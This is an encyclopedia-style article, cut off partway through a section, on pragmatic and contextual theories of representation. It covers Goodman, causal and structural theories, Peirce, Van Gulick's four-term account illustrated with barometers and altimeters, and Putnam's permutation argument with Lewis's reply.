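# Pragmatic and contextual accounts of representation

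## What it means to say that one thing represents another

In philosophy, one thing represents another when the first is about the second. Maps, photographs, sentences and scientific models represent things, and on the usual view so do thoughts and perceptions. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality".

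Pragmatic and contextual accounts of representation hold that a structure represents something only for a user, in a context, through what it enables that user to learn about its target or do to it. The structure may be a map, a scientific model, a pattern of brain activity or a state inside an artificial neural network. The American philosophers Robert Van Gulick and Hilary Putnam defended versions of this claim about the mind, and philosophers of science have defended others about models. Their opponents hold that at least some representations have their content whether or not anything uses them.

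### Vehicle, target, content and error

Suppose a street map of a small town leaves out Mill Lane, which joins the station to the river. The ink on the paper is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. The target is the town's actual street layout. The content is how the streets would have to be for the map to be accurate. That includes having no road from the station to the river. Since Mill Lane exists, the content is false of the target, and the map misrepresents the town.

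A representation's content is different from its target, the thing it represents. A map can have a town as its target even if its content is wrong about that town, and a map of Atlantis has content but no target, because Atlantis does not exist. Leaving Mill Lane off a street map is an error only because street maps are supposed to show every street. A railway map can omit the lane without being mistaken, even if it resembles the town no more closely than the street map does.

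Vehicles are harder to identify in the study of the mind. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) lists single neurons, the activity of whole populations of neurons and synchronised firing among the vehicles researchers have proposed. The word "vehicle" lets researchers discuss such a state before deciding what its content is, or whether it has any. Martínez separates the problem of why some things are representations at all, when river pebbles are not, from the problem of why a representation has the content it has. For example, many researchers believe that place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot, represent places, and a theory should explain why they do not represent days of the week.

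### The two-term picture

The simplest answer to both problems is that representing is a two-term relation, between vehicle and target alone. A vehicle V represents a target T if and only if V stands in some relation R to T. R has to run in one direction, since the map represents the town but not the reverse. It also has to allow a vehicle to misrepresent its target. Philosophers have proposed resemblance, causal covariation and structural correspondence as candidates for R.

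#### Resemblance

A portrait looks like its sitter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, Aristotle, Locke and Hume all seem to assume that the mind, too, represents things by being in states that resemble them.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the resemblance view of pictures in *Languages of Art* (1968), and widened the attack in the essay *Seven Strictures on Similarity*. Resemblance is symmetric, so a sitter resembles a portrait as much as the portrait resembles the sitter, but the sitter does not represent the portrait. Things also often resemble each other when neither represents the other, as with two dimes or two prints from the same negative. Resemblance also doesn't determine which of several similar-looking things a picture represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes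 a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks as much like Trudy as it does Judy, but it is still a photograph of Judy.

In his most general argument, Goodman counts the properties that things share. Suppose that two things resemble each other to the degree that they share properties, and treat a property as the class of things that have it. A world of n things contains 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty classes. Any two things belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them, because each of the remaining n − 2 things may be in the class or out of it. In a world of three things, a, b and c, the things a and b are both in the classes {a, b} and {a, b, c}, and every other pair also shares two classes. Since every pair shares the same number of properties, everything resembles everything else equally.

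In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson calls that conclusion absurd and examines ways to avoid it. One is to adopt a sparse conception of properties, on which only some classes correspond to real properties. This would restore degrees of resemblance, but it would not make resemblance run in one direction or distinguish Judy's photograph from Trudy's.

Goodman concluded that similarity depends on who makes the comparison, and when. At an airport check-in, for example, a spectator may sort the baggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination. Goodman based his own account of pictures on denotation, the relation between a label and what it labels, and held that the symbol system in use determines which resemblances matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) objects that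 he did not explain why particular pictures denote what they do. He regarded that as a question for historians and anthropologists.

#### Causal covariation

The photograph represents Judy presumably because she stood in front of the camera. This suggests looking for R in causes and the regularities they produce. Ryder (2009) explains in *Problems of representation II* that one fact carries information about another if it guarantees the other or makes it probable. The standard example is a thermometer. When its alcohol column is 3.5 centimetres high, the temperature is 10°C, and anyone who knew the height could work out the temperature.

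Relations of this kind are very common. Tree trunks, smoke and ringing telephones all carry information about their causes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they do not represent those causes in the way a thought represents its object. The weaker definitions also bring back the problem of symmetry. On one that Martínez reports, A indicates B if A raises the probability of B, or P(B | A) > P(B). That inequality holds exactly when P(A | B) > P(A), so the temperature indicates the height of the column just as the column indicates the temperature. To avoid this symmetry, the theorist must add something else, such as the direction of causation or a function.

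The larger difficulty is explaining error. Martínez describes a toy theory, which nobody has held, on which a representation has the content C if and only if C causes it. Suppose that a red wall causes a certain visual state, and that a white wall under a hidden red lamp causes the same state. Intuitively, the viewer is mistaken about the white wall. But on the toy theory the state means "a red wall, or a white wall under a red lamp", which is true in both cases. The theory leaves no room for error, because anything that causes a state becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

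The thermometer example shows why the informational account is hard to repair. If some alcohol leaks through a small hole in the glass, the column might stand at 3.5 centimetres, its normal height at 10°C, when the temperature is 12°C. If carrying information requires a guarantee, a column at that height has never carried the information that it is 10°C. It carries only a long disjunction: the glass is intact and it is 10°C, or there is a hole of a certain size and it is 10.5°C, and so on. If a high probability is enough, the theorist has to decide how high. In Ryder's example, a person judges that a tuba is present. The judgement correlates most strongly with a tuba seen close up in good light, which is too narrow to be its content, but a looser standard starts to include a euphonium held by a small person.

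Another repair is to count only what happens under normal conditions. Dennis Stampe, who did much to start the modern discussion of causal theories, proposed in 1977 that a stump's rings represent the tree's age provided the weather was normal while the tree grew, since a severe drought can keep it from growing a ring. Martínez asks who decides which conditions are normal. If neuroscientists decide this for a brain area, the resulting theory describes what the area's activity represents for neuroscientists, when the aim was to find out what it represents for the animal.

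#### Structural correspondence

The parts of a good street map are related to one another as the streets are, though the map need not look like the town and the town does not cause the map in any simple way. This is a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among the parts of the vehicle mirror relations among the parts of the target. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn applied the idea to mental images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that every part of a mental image corresponds to a part of the object, and that the image preserves the relative distances between the object's parts. The distance between two parts of an image may be the number of computational steps needed to combine stored information about them, rather than a spatial distance.

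This version handles the missing lane better than covariation does, because a mapping can hold in most places and fail in one. But correspondences are too easy to find. If the town has forty junctions, any forty pebbles can be paired with them in any order, and two pebbles can be called "linked" whenever a street joins their junctions. The links then mirror the streets exactly, however the pebbles are arranged. Defenders of correspondence reply that "linked" was invented for the purpose, and they restrict which relations count. But ordinary relations also produce many correspondences. Three cups in order of weight mirror three villages in order of distance from the sea, and they equally mirror three sisters in order of age. Putnam's example of an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill makes a similar point about likeness.

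It is also hard to explain by correspondence alone what a map represents. The map without Mill Lane corresponds only imperfectly to the real town, but it would correspond perfectly to an imaginary town with no such road. If the degree of correspondence determined what the map represents, it would be an accurate map of the imaginary town. For it to be an inaccurate map of the real town, something else must make it a map of that town.

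### Derived and original content

A printed map represents a town because people made it as a map of that town and read it as one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of the sign "%", which people use to mean percent, and the red octagon, which they use to mean stop. Such things have derived content, which means they get their meaning from the people who use them. Original content, also called underived, is content that a thing has without getting it from users in this way. Thoughts are the main candidate, since people could think about percentages before they had agreed on a sign for them. Infants also appear to represent things before they understand any language.

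Original content differs from what the British philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning, as when smoke means fire. Natural meaning does not depend on convention, but it also cannot be false. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this sense, then Colleen has measles. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" can be false, and so can the thought that she does. A theory of the mind that accepts original content therefore has to explain how content can be false as well as how it can be unborrowed, and causal relations alone seem to explain only how it can be unborrowed.

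For derived content the disjunction problem has an easy solution. Users read a height of 3.5 centimetres as 10°C, so the leaking thermometer is wrong when it shows that height at 12°C. Ryder accepts this answer for thermometers but warns that it cannot explain all representation, because it relies on mental states of the user that already have content. If those states also needed a user to give them content, that user's states would need another user, and so on without end. He concludes that some representations seem not to depend on use or interpretation for their content.

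That argument is strong against anyone who thinks the user must be an interpreter who understands the vehicle. It is weaker if a user need not understand anything, for example if it can be a mechanism that merely adjusts behaviour to the state of the vehicle, because the regress could then stop there. Much of the later disagreement is about whether such a simple user is enough to give a state content.

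Some philosophers reject the distinction between original and derived intentionality. According to *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Daniel Dennett claims that humans have only derived intentionality and that it does not differ from the original kind. The paper argues that he establishes neither claim for the contents of thoughts. Many philosophers have held that sentences inherit their content from the thoughts they express, but Donald Davidson suggested that the kind of thought humans have is impossible without language, in which case the dependence might be mutual.

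### Peirce's three-place account of signs

In a paper of 1867, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated representation as a relation among three things. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes him as saying that a sign "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* illustrates his scheme with a molehill on a lawn, where the molehill is the sign and the mole is its object. The interpretant is roughly the understanding that the sign produces in someone who takes it as a sign of moles. Peirce held that a sign signifies only in being interpreted.

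Peirce kept resemblance and causation, the relations that two-term theorists rely on, but treated them as grounds for interpretation. He called a sign an icon if people interpret it through a quality that it shares with its object, as they do a portrait. It is an index if they rely on a factual connection such as causation, and a symbol if they rely on a convention, as with words. A molehill can therefore stand for a mole even though its colour and size are irrelevant, because the gardener relies only on the fact that moles make molehills.

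Peirce's early version also ran into the regress. He took each interpretant to be a further sign of the same object, with its own interpretant, so that every sign belongs to a chain with no first or last member. This did not trouble him, because he held that every thought is shaped by earlier thoughts. By 1903 he had dropped the claim that an infinite chain precedes every sign. Philosophers who want to explain how content arises in a physical world can hardly accept an endless supply of earlier content, so those who keep a third place in the relation have to fill it with something that doesn't require one.

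Accounts of representation differ on who or what can be the user of a representation, and on whether there is any content without a user. A forester can learn a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses them, and for that reason Martínez finds it awkward to call them representations. The same applies to brain activity that a neuroscientist can interpret, unless something in the animal also uses it. If only people can be users, such activity may represent something only for the scientist. If a part of an organism or a machine can be a user, there may be representations that no person has ever interpreted. If content exists without any user, the two-term picture is right, and it lacks only the correct relation between a representation and what it represents.

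## Van Gulick's four-term relation: representation, target, user and context

The third term in Peirce's relation is the understanding that a sign produces in an interpreter. In *Reduction, Emergence and Other Recent Options on the Mind/Body Problem*, Van Gulick (2001) makes the third term a user, which he describes by its causal structure, and adds the context of use as a fourth. This leaves open whether the user has to understand anything, so a rat may count as a user, as a person with a map does.

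The paper surveys positions on how the mind is related to the brain, and Van Gulick says he means to act largely as a guide to them. The passage on representation takes up only about two pages, but he states the four-term view as his own and cites an earlier chapter of his in support.

### From two terms to four

Van Gulick approaches representation by asking what it would take for a second theory to serve the same purposes as a first. One test is whether the second can express everything the first can. For each term in the first that refers to some item X, the second needs a term or combination of terms that also refers to X. This test relies on the two-term picture, since it considers only a representation R and the item X it stands for. Van Gulick accepts the test as legitimate but objects that it leaves out other things that representing depends on.

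Leaving out a term is often harmless. People who face the same way can say "the chemist's is on the left" without saying whose left they mean. If two of them face each other, they have to specify, because the shop is on one person's left and the other's right. If Van Gulick is right, "R represents X" is a similar shorthand, which works as long as everyone has the same user and context in mind.

He holds that what R succeeds in representing depends on:

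- the causal structure of the user, U
- the social and physical context, C, in which U applies R
- the modes of causal and epistemic access that R gives U when U uses it in C

The full statement is therefore "R represents X for U in C". Access need not be a separate term, because R, U and C together determine what U can learn about X and do to it. Van Gulick says the relation has at least four terms and that one could easily add more, such as the goals for which U applies R.

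The user's causal structure includes whatever in the user affects what it can get from R. A walker who never learned to read contour lines cannot find a hill's height from a map, but a companion who did learn can. Context also affects what R represents, even when the user stays the same. An arrow on a wall sign points to the exit only while the sign hangs where the builders put it, and a raised hand is a bid only at an auction.

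Epistemic access to a target is the ability to learn about it and predict it, and causal access is the ability to act on it. A barometer gives its owner epistemic access to the weather but no causal access, since moving the needle does not change the weather. Both are kinds of access that a state gives its user to something else, whereas the philosopher Ned Block's term "access consciousness" concerns an organism's access to its own states. Van Gulick's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consciousness* (2004) describes a state as conscious in Block's sense if the organism can generally draw on the information in it.

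### The rat and the economist

In one of Van Gulick's two examples, a scientist judges that a structure in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, serves as an allocentric representation of the rat's surroundings, meaning that it represents where places are relative to each other rather than to the rat's body. In the other, people judge that an economist's model successfully represents how changes in interest rates affect housing markets. He holds that both judgements are justified by the practical access that the structure or model gives its user in the context where the user applies it.

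In the first example the user is presumably the rat, and we can judge its access from what it can do. Suppose a rat has learned to find food by turning left at a junction, and an experimenter then starts it from the opposite side. The rat will turn right if it can use information about where the food is in the room, but if it has stored only the turn, it will turn left again and miss the food. If an experimenter works out the rat's position from the firing of its neurons, the user is instead the experimenter.

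The economist's model can have several users. A central bank that sets interest rates could use it to slow a rise in house prices, while a small investor could only use it to forecast prices. The bank has causal and epistemic access to the housing market through the model, and the investor has only epistemic access. But it would be odd to say that the model represents one thing for the bank and another for the investor. Some differences in access therefore seem not to affect content, and Van Gulick's passage contains no rule for telling which ones do.

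Changing the context raises a similar difficulty. An economist might build the model for a country where most mortgages have variable rates, then apply it to one where most borrowers have thirty-year fixed rates. The forecasts would probably be poor. It is more natural to conclude that the model misrepresents the second market than that it represents something else.

### The barometer and the altimeter

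An aneroid capsule, a sealed metal box containing very little air, swells when the pressure outside falls and shrinks when it rises. In a barometer, levers turn this movement into a reading of pressure. Because pressure falls as an aircraft climbs, levers in its altimeter can turn the movement of an identical capsule into a reading of height.

The weight of the air determines how fast pressure falls with height. Near sea level, in the standard atmosphere for which manufacturers calibrate altimeters, a cubic metre of air has a mass of about 1.225 kilograms, so it weighs about 12 newtons (1.225 × 9.81). Climbing one metre leaves one cubic metre less air above each square metre, so the pressure falls by about 12 pascals, or 0.12 hectopascals (hPa). A fall of 1 hPa therefore corresponds to a climb of about 8.3 metres, and 12 hPa to about 100 metres.

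An altimeter also needs a reference pressure, which the pilot sets with a knob. This is usually the current pressure at sea level, so the altimeter shows height above the sea. Suppose a weather observer and a pilot are at an airfield at sea level, and their instruments contain identical capsules. In each instrument, the vehicle is the state of the capsule.

| Situation | Observer's barometer | Pilot's altimeter | What has changed |
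|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure is 1013 hPa, and the pilot has set the altimeter to 1013 | 1013 hPa, correct | 0 m, correct | Starting point |
| The weather lowers the pressure to 1001 hPa | 1001 hPa, correct | 100 m, wrong | Both capsules swell, and the pressure at sea level no longer matches the pilot's setting |
| The pilot resets the altimeter to 1001 | 1001 hPa, correct | 0 m, correct | The rule by which the pilot's side turns the capsule's state into a height |

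The two capsules are in the same state throughout, but their users, the observer and the pilot, use them to deal with different targets. When the weather changes, the observer's target changes and the barometer follows it. The pilot's target, the aircraft's height, stays at zero, so the swelling capsule produces an error. The error comes from the context, because the altimeter gives the right height only when the pressure at sea level matches its setting.

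Resetting the altimeter isolates the user's contribution. Neither the capsule nor the aircraft moves, but the content changes from "100 metres" to "0 metres". A theory limited to the capsule and the aircraft could not explain that change.

An observer can make the pilot's mistake in reverse. If she carries the barometer up a 100-metre hill on a day of steady weather, its reading will fall by 12 hPa. The reading correctly measures the pressure around her, but if she takes it as a sign of the weather, she will expect a storm that is not coming. The capsule gives her access to the weather only while she stays at the same height, just as it gives the pilot access to height only while the weather stays the same.

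Van Gulick mentions goals as a possible further term, and they also matter in aviation. Above a certain altitude, pilots set their altimeters to a standard 1013.25 hPa whatever the pressure at sea level. If that pressure is really 1001 hPa, the altimeters read about 100 metres too high. This error is dangerous for a pilot who wants to clear a mountain but harmless for pilots who want to keep a safe distance from one another, because every altimeter is out by about the same amount and the differences between their readings remain roughly right. One could also treat the pilot's purpose as part of the context. Van Gulick's account allows either treatment, since he says only that there are at least four terms.

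A defender of the two-term picture can reply that both capsules represent air pressure, and that the pilot infers the height from it. The altimeter's capsule would then still be right about the pressure after the weather changed, and the mistake would be in the pilot's inference. This reply fits a theory based on causal covariation, since pressure is the more immediate cause of the swelling. It does not fit how pilots treat the altimeter, because the dial shows height and they regard it as wrong when the height is wrong. But pilots and manufacturers have decided what the dial is for, so its content is derived. The example is good evidence that derived content depends on the user and the context. Extending this claim to a rat's brain, which nobody designed as an instrument, needs a separate argument.

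### Two readings of the claim about access

Van Gulick's wording allows two different claims about how access relates to content. He writes that what R represents is "crucially dependent upon" the user, the context and the access. This suggests that access determines, or at least helps determine, R's content. A few lines later he writes that access "justifies us in viewing it as having the representational content that it does". This suggests that access is our evidence for the content.

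Suppose someone finds an old aneroid instrument with an unmarked dial, and discovers that it helps her to forecast the weather and to estimate heights on a walk. If access is evidence of content, she has evidence for two hypotheses about what the instrument shows, and a further fact, such as what its maker intended, may decide between them. If access constitutes content, the instrument represents the weather for her when she uses it in one way and height when she uses it in the other. She could learn from the maker's intention what it used to represent for other people.

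#### If access makes the content

On this reading, a state that gives no user access to a target has no content about that target. New users can also give an old vehicle new content. A stump's rings represent something different for a climate historian who uses them to date droughts than for a forester who wants the tree's age. This is a natural result if representation is always for someone.

The reading also needs an account of error. When the weather has changed and the pilot has not reset the altimeter, she cannot reliably learn her height from it. But the altimeter still has to represent her as being at 100 metres, or it would not be wrong. The access that fixes content therefore cannot be the access she has on that occasion. It would have to be something like the access pilots have when they set the instrument properly in suitable conditions. The theorist must then explain which conditions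 count as suitable, which again raises Martínez's question about who decides what is normal. Critics can also ask why content should survive the loss of access if access is what creates it.

Epistemic access may itself involve content. Learning from an altimeter that an aircraft is at 100 metres means coming to believe it, and a belief already has content. An account that explained all content through epistemic access would then face the regress that Ryder describes. One way to avoid this regress is to start from causal access. If a rat gets to its food because its brain state matches the layout of the room, one can describe its success without saying that it believes anything. Van Gulick describes the user by its causal structure, which fits this approach, although he does not say in the passage whether he would adopt it.

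#### If access is evidence of the content

This claim is weaker, and opponents of the pragmatic account can accept it. Someone who thinks that a map represents a town by structural correspondence will also expect a good map to help people find their way, and will take their success as a sign that the correspondence holds. The claim supports finding out what a state represents by examining what its user can do with it, but it leaves open what gives the state its content.

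Evidence of this kind is also fallible. With the standard setting, an airliner's altimeter may be out by 100 metres as a measure of height above the sea, but the crew can still use it successfully to stay clear of other aircraft. A visitor to the cockpit who noticed this success might conclude that the altimeter showed their height above the sea correctly. Successful use shows that the user has access to something, but finding out what it is can take more work.

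To support the four-term relation, Van Gulick needs the stronger of the two readings, that access makes the content. The weaker reading, that access is good evidence of the content, would not show that representing has four terms. The stronger reading implies the weaker, but not the reverse, since something can be evidence for a fact without bringing it about. His examples of the rat and the economist support only the weaker reading, because in both, people judge that something represents, and access justifies the judgement. The barometer and altimeter give more support to the stronger reading, because the content changes with the user while the capsule stays the same.

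### Whether content comes in degrees

Van Gulick writes that success in representing is largely a matter of "whether and how fully" a representation gives practical access to its target. Access comes in degrees. One altimeter may be more precise than another, work in a wider range of conditions, or let the pilot do more. If access gives a representation its content, then it seems that either content also comes in degrees or a representation has content only once access passes some threshold.

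Neither option is attractive as it stands. The street map without Mill Lane gives a little less access to the town than a complete map does, but it represents the town to the same degree, as having one street fewer. A threshold avoids partial content, but the theorist has to say where it lies, a difficulty that informational theories also have.

Part of the difference in access can be treated as a difference in content. Suppose that a worn capsule responds only to within 5 hPa, while a new one responds to within 0.5 hPa. Near sea level these margins correspond to about 42 metres and 4 metres. When both needles point to 100 metres, it is reasonable to take the worn altimeter as showing a height between roughly 58 and 142 metres, and the new one as showing between 96 and 104. Both represent the aircraft's height, but the worn one has less precise content. This approach accounts for precision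 but not reliability, because an altimeter that sticks on one flight in ten does not have vaguer content on the other nine.

Van Gulick's word "success" suggests another answer. The degree of access might measure how good a representation is, while its content is all or nothing. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim that access makes content, since something has to settle which town a map is about before anyone can judge how good a map of it it is. The evidential reading avoids the problem, because evidence can be stronger or weaker even when what it supports does not come in degrees.

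In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Van Gulick compares an organism whose senses connect only to simple movements, or to a few fixed mechanisms for feeding or grabbing prey, with one that can use its spatial information to navigate flexibly and to pursue whatever other aims it has. He speaks of the representation of space in both, but regards it as more unified and integrated in the second. He was writing about what consciousness might be for, not about what gives states their content, but the comparison suggests that a state's content could become richer as its user can do more with it, with no point at which it starts to represent.

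### Functionalism and the user

Van Gulick's interest in mental content goes back at least to 1980. Philosophie.ch's *Robert van Gulick* lists his papers "Functionalism, Information and Content" (1980) and "Mental Representation: A Functionalist View" (1982), and PhilPeople lists "A Functionalist Plea for Self-Consciousness" (1988). Functionalists define a mental state by what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause, and allow that different physical states can play this causal role in different creatures.

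A functionalist has to say when two systems are functionally equivalent. In *Functionalism as a Theory of Mind*, Van Gulick (1982) rejects two simple answers. The first is that equivalence depends only on the kind of abstract features that define an automaton, such as which internal state follows which. The capsules show why someone might agree with him, since they go through the same states in the same order while one shows pressure and the other shows height. The second is that equivalence depends only on causal relations to behaviour, described without mentioning what the behaviour is about or aimed at. We could then say that a rat's legs moved in a certain way, but not that the rat was looking for food.

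That second rejection matters for the four-term relation. If describing a user's causal structure means describing what the user is looking for or trying to avoid, then the relation explains the content of one state by relying on the content of others. This would be a serious fault in a theory meant to build content out of things that have none, but it is less serious if the aim is to say how a state's content depends on the rest of the system and its surroundings.

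Van Gulick's later remarks on understanding suggest an account based on abilities. In the encyclopedia entry, he gives the examples of scanning a room, recalling the courses of a restaurant meal, and planning and carrying out a shopping trip. In each case, he says, people direct their experiences in ways that "manifest an implicit practical understanding" of what those experiences are about. Understanding a representation would then largely consist in being able to use it appropriately, so it would not require a further interpreter inside the head. But "manifest" has the same ambiguity as his claim about access, because an ability can show that someone understands without constituting that understanding.

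Van Gulick cites a 1992 chapter, "Nonreductive materialism and intertheoretical constraint", for the 2001 survey's claim about access. He also cites it for the view that mental concepts do not reduce to physical ones, which he thinks the pragmatic account supports. Near the end of the survey, he says that physicalists of his kind typically hold such an account "for quite independent and general reasons", but the passage on representation gives few of them. Van Gulick (2010), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Teleo-Pragmatic Theory of Mind*, starts instead from a functionalist theory of mind, which he calls teleo-pragmatic, and holds that it leads to a "strongly contextualist and pragmatic view of theories and models". The case for saying that a scientist's model represents only for a user then rests partly on a theory of the scientist's mind.

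## Putnam on why no mark or mental image refers by itself

Hilary Putnam's case against the two-term picture starts from examples rather than from a theory of the user's mind. In the first chapter of *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he describes marks, images and strings of words that exactly match real representations, and asks whether they represent anything. He mostly discusses reference, the relation between a word or thought and the thing it picks out. He concludes that nothing refers because of its intrinsic features alone, the features it would keep in any surroundings.

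### From the ant's track to mental images

Putnam imagines an ant crawling over sand and leaving a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. He expects most people to deny, on reflection, that the ant has drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to depict anything. Likeness is therefore not sufficient for reference, nor is it necessary, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" looks nothing like the man. Putnam adds that if the ant's line happened to spell the name, it still would not refer to Churchill, although the same shape in a newspaper would.

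The ant's lack of intention does not fully explain why its line fails to depict Churchill. To intend to draw Churchill, a person must already be able to think about him, so we would still have to explain how thoughts refer. Many people assume that thoughts refer by nature. Putnam compares this assumption to the old belief that a name has a magical connection with its bearer.

Putnam's main example is a planet whose inhabitants have never seen a tree. A passing spaceship drops a picture of one, and they study it. One of them now has a mental image exactly like an Earth person's image of a tree, but Putnam denies that it represents a tree for her. A causal chain runs from real trees through the picture to her, and an opponent might say that this makes her image represent a tree. So Putnam changes the story and makes the "picture" an accident of spilled paint. Her mental image is the same as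 before, but no causal chain connects it to trees.

Putnam argues that words in the mind do not refer by themselves either. He imagines someone who knows no Japanese but who, under hypnosis, has Japanese sentences running through his head and feels that he understands them. The person does not understand them, because he could not use them appropriately. Putnam infers that concepts are at least partly abilities. This is close to Van Gulick's idea of a practical understanding that people show in what they do.

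These examples refute the view that an image or word refers by its intrinsic features, but they are a weaker objection to the two-term picture as a whole. Someone who thinks R is a causal relation can agree that neither the ant's tracing nor the spilled paint refers to anything, since both lack the right cause. To show that a user is necessary, Putnam would have to rule out every relation a vehicle could have to its target without a user.

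### The permutation argument

Putnam's second argument concerns a whole language instead of a single mark. He shows that even if people knew which sentences of their language were true, this would not settle what the words refer to.

A room contains only a cat, a rug and a lamp. The cat is on the rug, and nothing else is on anything. A small language has a name for each object, the predicate "is a cat" and the relation "is on". A permutation reassigns the objects among themselves, one to one. One such permutation sends the cat to the rug, the rug to the lamp and the lamp to the cat.

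| Expression | Standard interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | the cat | the rug |
| "Rug" | the rug | the lamp |
| "Lamp" | the lamp | the cat |
| "is a cat" | true of the cat only | true of the rug only |
| "is on" | holds only from the cat to the rug | holds only from the rug to the lamp |

"Felix is a cat" is true on both interpretations. On the permuted one, "Felix" refers to the rug, and "is a cat" is true of the rug. "Felix is on Rug" also stays true, because "Rug" now refers to the lamp and "is on" now relates the rug to the lamp. "Lamp is a cat" stays false, because "Lamp" now refers to the cat and "is a cat" is true only of the rug.

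The same holds for every other sentence of the language. Call the permutation p. If a name referred to x, it now refers to p(x), and if a relation held between x and y, it now holds between p(x) and p(y). Simple sentences therefore keep their truth values. So do sentences built with "not" and "and", whose truth depends only on the truth of their parts. Sentences with "every" and "some" keep theirs because p neither adds nor removes objects. Three objects have 3! = 6 permutations, one of which changes nothing, so this language has five rival interpretations. With ten named objects there would be 3,628,799. Putnam gives a general proof in the book's appendix, and *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates it with a language of three words and five objects.

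Someone might hope to rule out the rivals by asking which sentences would be true in other possible situations. Putnam's answer is a reinterpretation of "A cat is on a mat" that depends on the situation:

- If a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to trees.
- If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, "cat" applies to cats and "mat" to mats.
- If no cat is on a mat, "cat" applies to cherries and "mat" to quarks.

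The reinterpreted sentence, like the original, is true in the first two situations and false in the last. In the actual world, some cats are on mats and some cherries are on trees, so "cat" would refer to cherries.

The argument is a serious problem for anyone who relies on structural correspondence alone, because the permuted interpretation mirrors the room as exactly as the standard one does, just as forty pebbles can mirror a town's junctions in any order. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) traces the basic idea to M. H. A. Newman, who used it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Putnam later adapted it to computation, arguing that any ordinary physical system implements any automaton.

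In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) had already used related results from logic against what he called metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passed every possible test might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out the steps. Suppose such an ideal theory is consistent, can be stated in first-order logic, and correctly describes the world as infinite. By the completeness theorem, some collection of objects makes the theory true. By the upward Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, so does a collection of the same size as the world. Matching that collection one to one with the things in the world gives an interpretation on which the theory is true of the world. If nothing rules that interpretation out, the ideal theory cannot be false.

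According to PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument*, Putnam regarded radical indeterminacy of reference as a reductio of metaphysical realism, an absurd consequence that shows the view to be wrong. He therefore did not conclude that "cat" might really refer to cherries.

### Lewis's reply and the charge of "just more theory"

The natural objection is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat". Putnam replied that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. Adding "cats cause our uses of 'cat'" to the list of true sentences does not rule out the permuted interpretation, because "cause" can be reinterpreted too. On that interpretation, "cause" stands for a different relation, which cherries bear to uses of "cat", so the added sentence is also true.

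David Lewis thought this reply confused a constraint with a description of it. On his view, the correct interpretation has to conform to the constraint, whatever it is, and not just make a theory about the constraint come out true. A low bridge stops a tall lorry because of the bridge's height, and reinterpreting the sign that gives the height would not let the lorry through. Similarly, if causation fixes reference, it does so whether or not anyone has the words to say so.

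Lewis admits that a sceptic can always keep the dispute going by asking what fixes the reference of the words in each answer. He thinks this shows only that one can be right without being able to win the argument. He finds a better motive for the charge in Putnam's remark that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If people fixed reference entirely by stipulation, any constraint on reference would just be one more thing they said or thought. Lewis concludes from the paradox that stipulation alone cannot fix reference.

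The constraint Lewis favours concerns the things referred to. Classes that follow real similarities and differences in nature are more eligible as referents than arbitrary collections. Eligibility comes in degrees. Lewis ranks the silver things above the metal things, the green things below both, and the grue things lower still. ("Grue", Nelson Goodman's term, applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue.) But even the grue things are more eligible than most classes, which are completely miscellaneous. The best interpretation balances making people's theories true with giving their words eligible referents.

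Cherries are about as natural a class as cats, so eligibility does not rule out the cherry interpretation if we consider only the word "cat". But "purrs" and "has kittens" would also have to apply to cherries, and only to the counterparts of the cats that purr or have kittens. Those cherries have nothing else in common. As the language grows, the cherry interpretation needs more of these arbitrary classes, which makes it less eligible than the ordinary one.

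Lewis reports that in 1982 Putnam called the talk of elite classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis expects Putnam to treat eligibility as he had treated causation, by taking the theory of eligibility as another set of sentences to reinterpret. Lewis replies, as before, that the referents must actually be eligible.

Lewis seems right about the distinction. The permutation argument shows that the truth of sentences does not fix what words refer to, but not that nothing else could. His case for eligibility is weaker. He infers that some constraint must exist because the alternative is incredible, but says only that he is inclined to favour eligibility.

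His distinction helps defenders of the pragmatic account. If someone says "get the cat off the rug" and the listener lifts the cat, the access the word gives them is a fact about what they do and does not depend on any theory they hold about reference. But eligibility is a property of the target. If eligibility helps fix what words refer to, then part of what fixes content depends on neither the user nor the context.

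### Twin Earth and the brains in a vat

Putnam had done much to make the causal view of reference popular. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* explains that causality anchored language to the world in his earlier work, but in his argument against realism he treated it as just another relation. These positions need not contradict each other because, as Lewis points out, Putnam could still regard the causal theory as a good theory of reference even if it could not rescue metaphysical realism.

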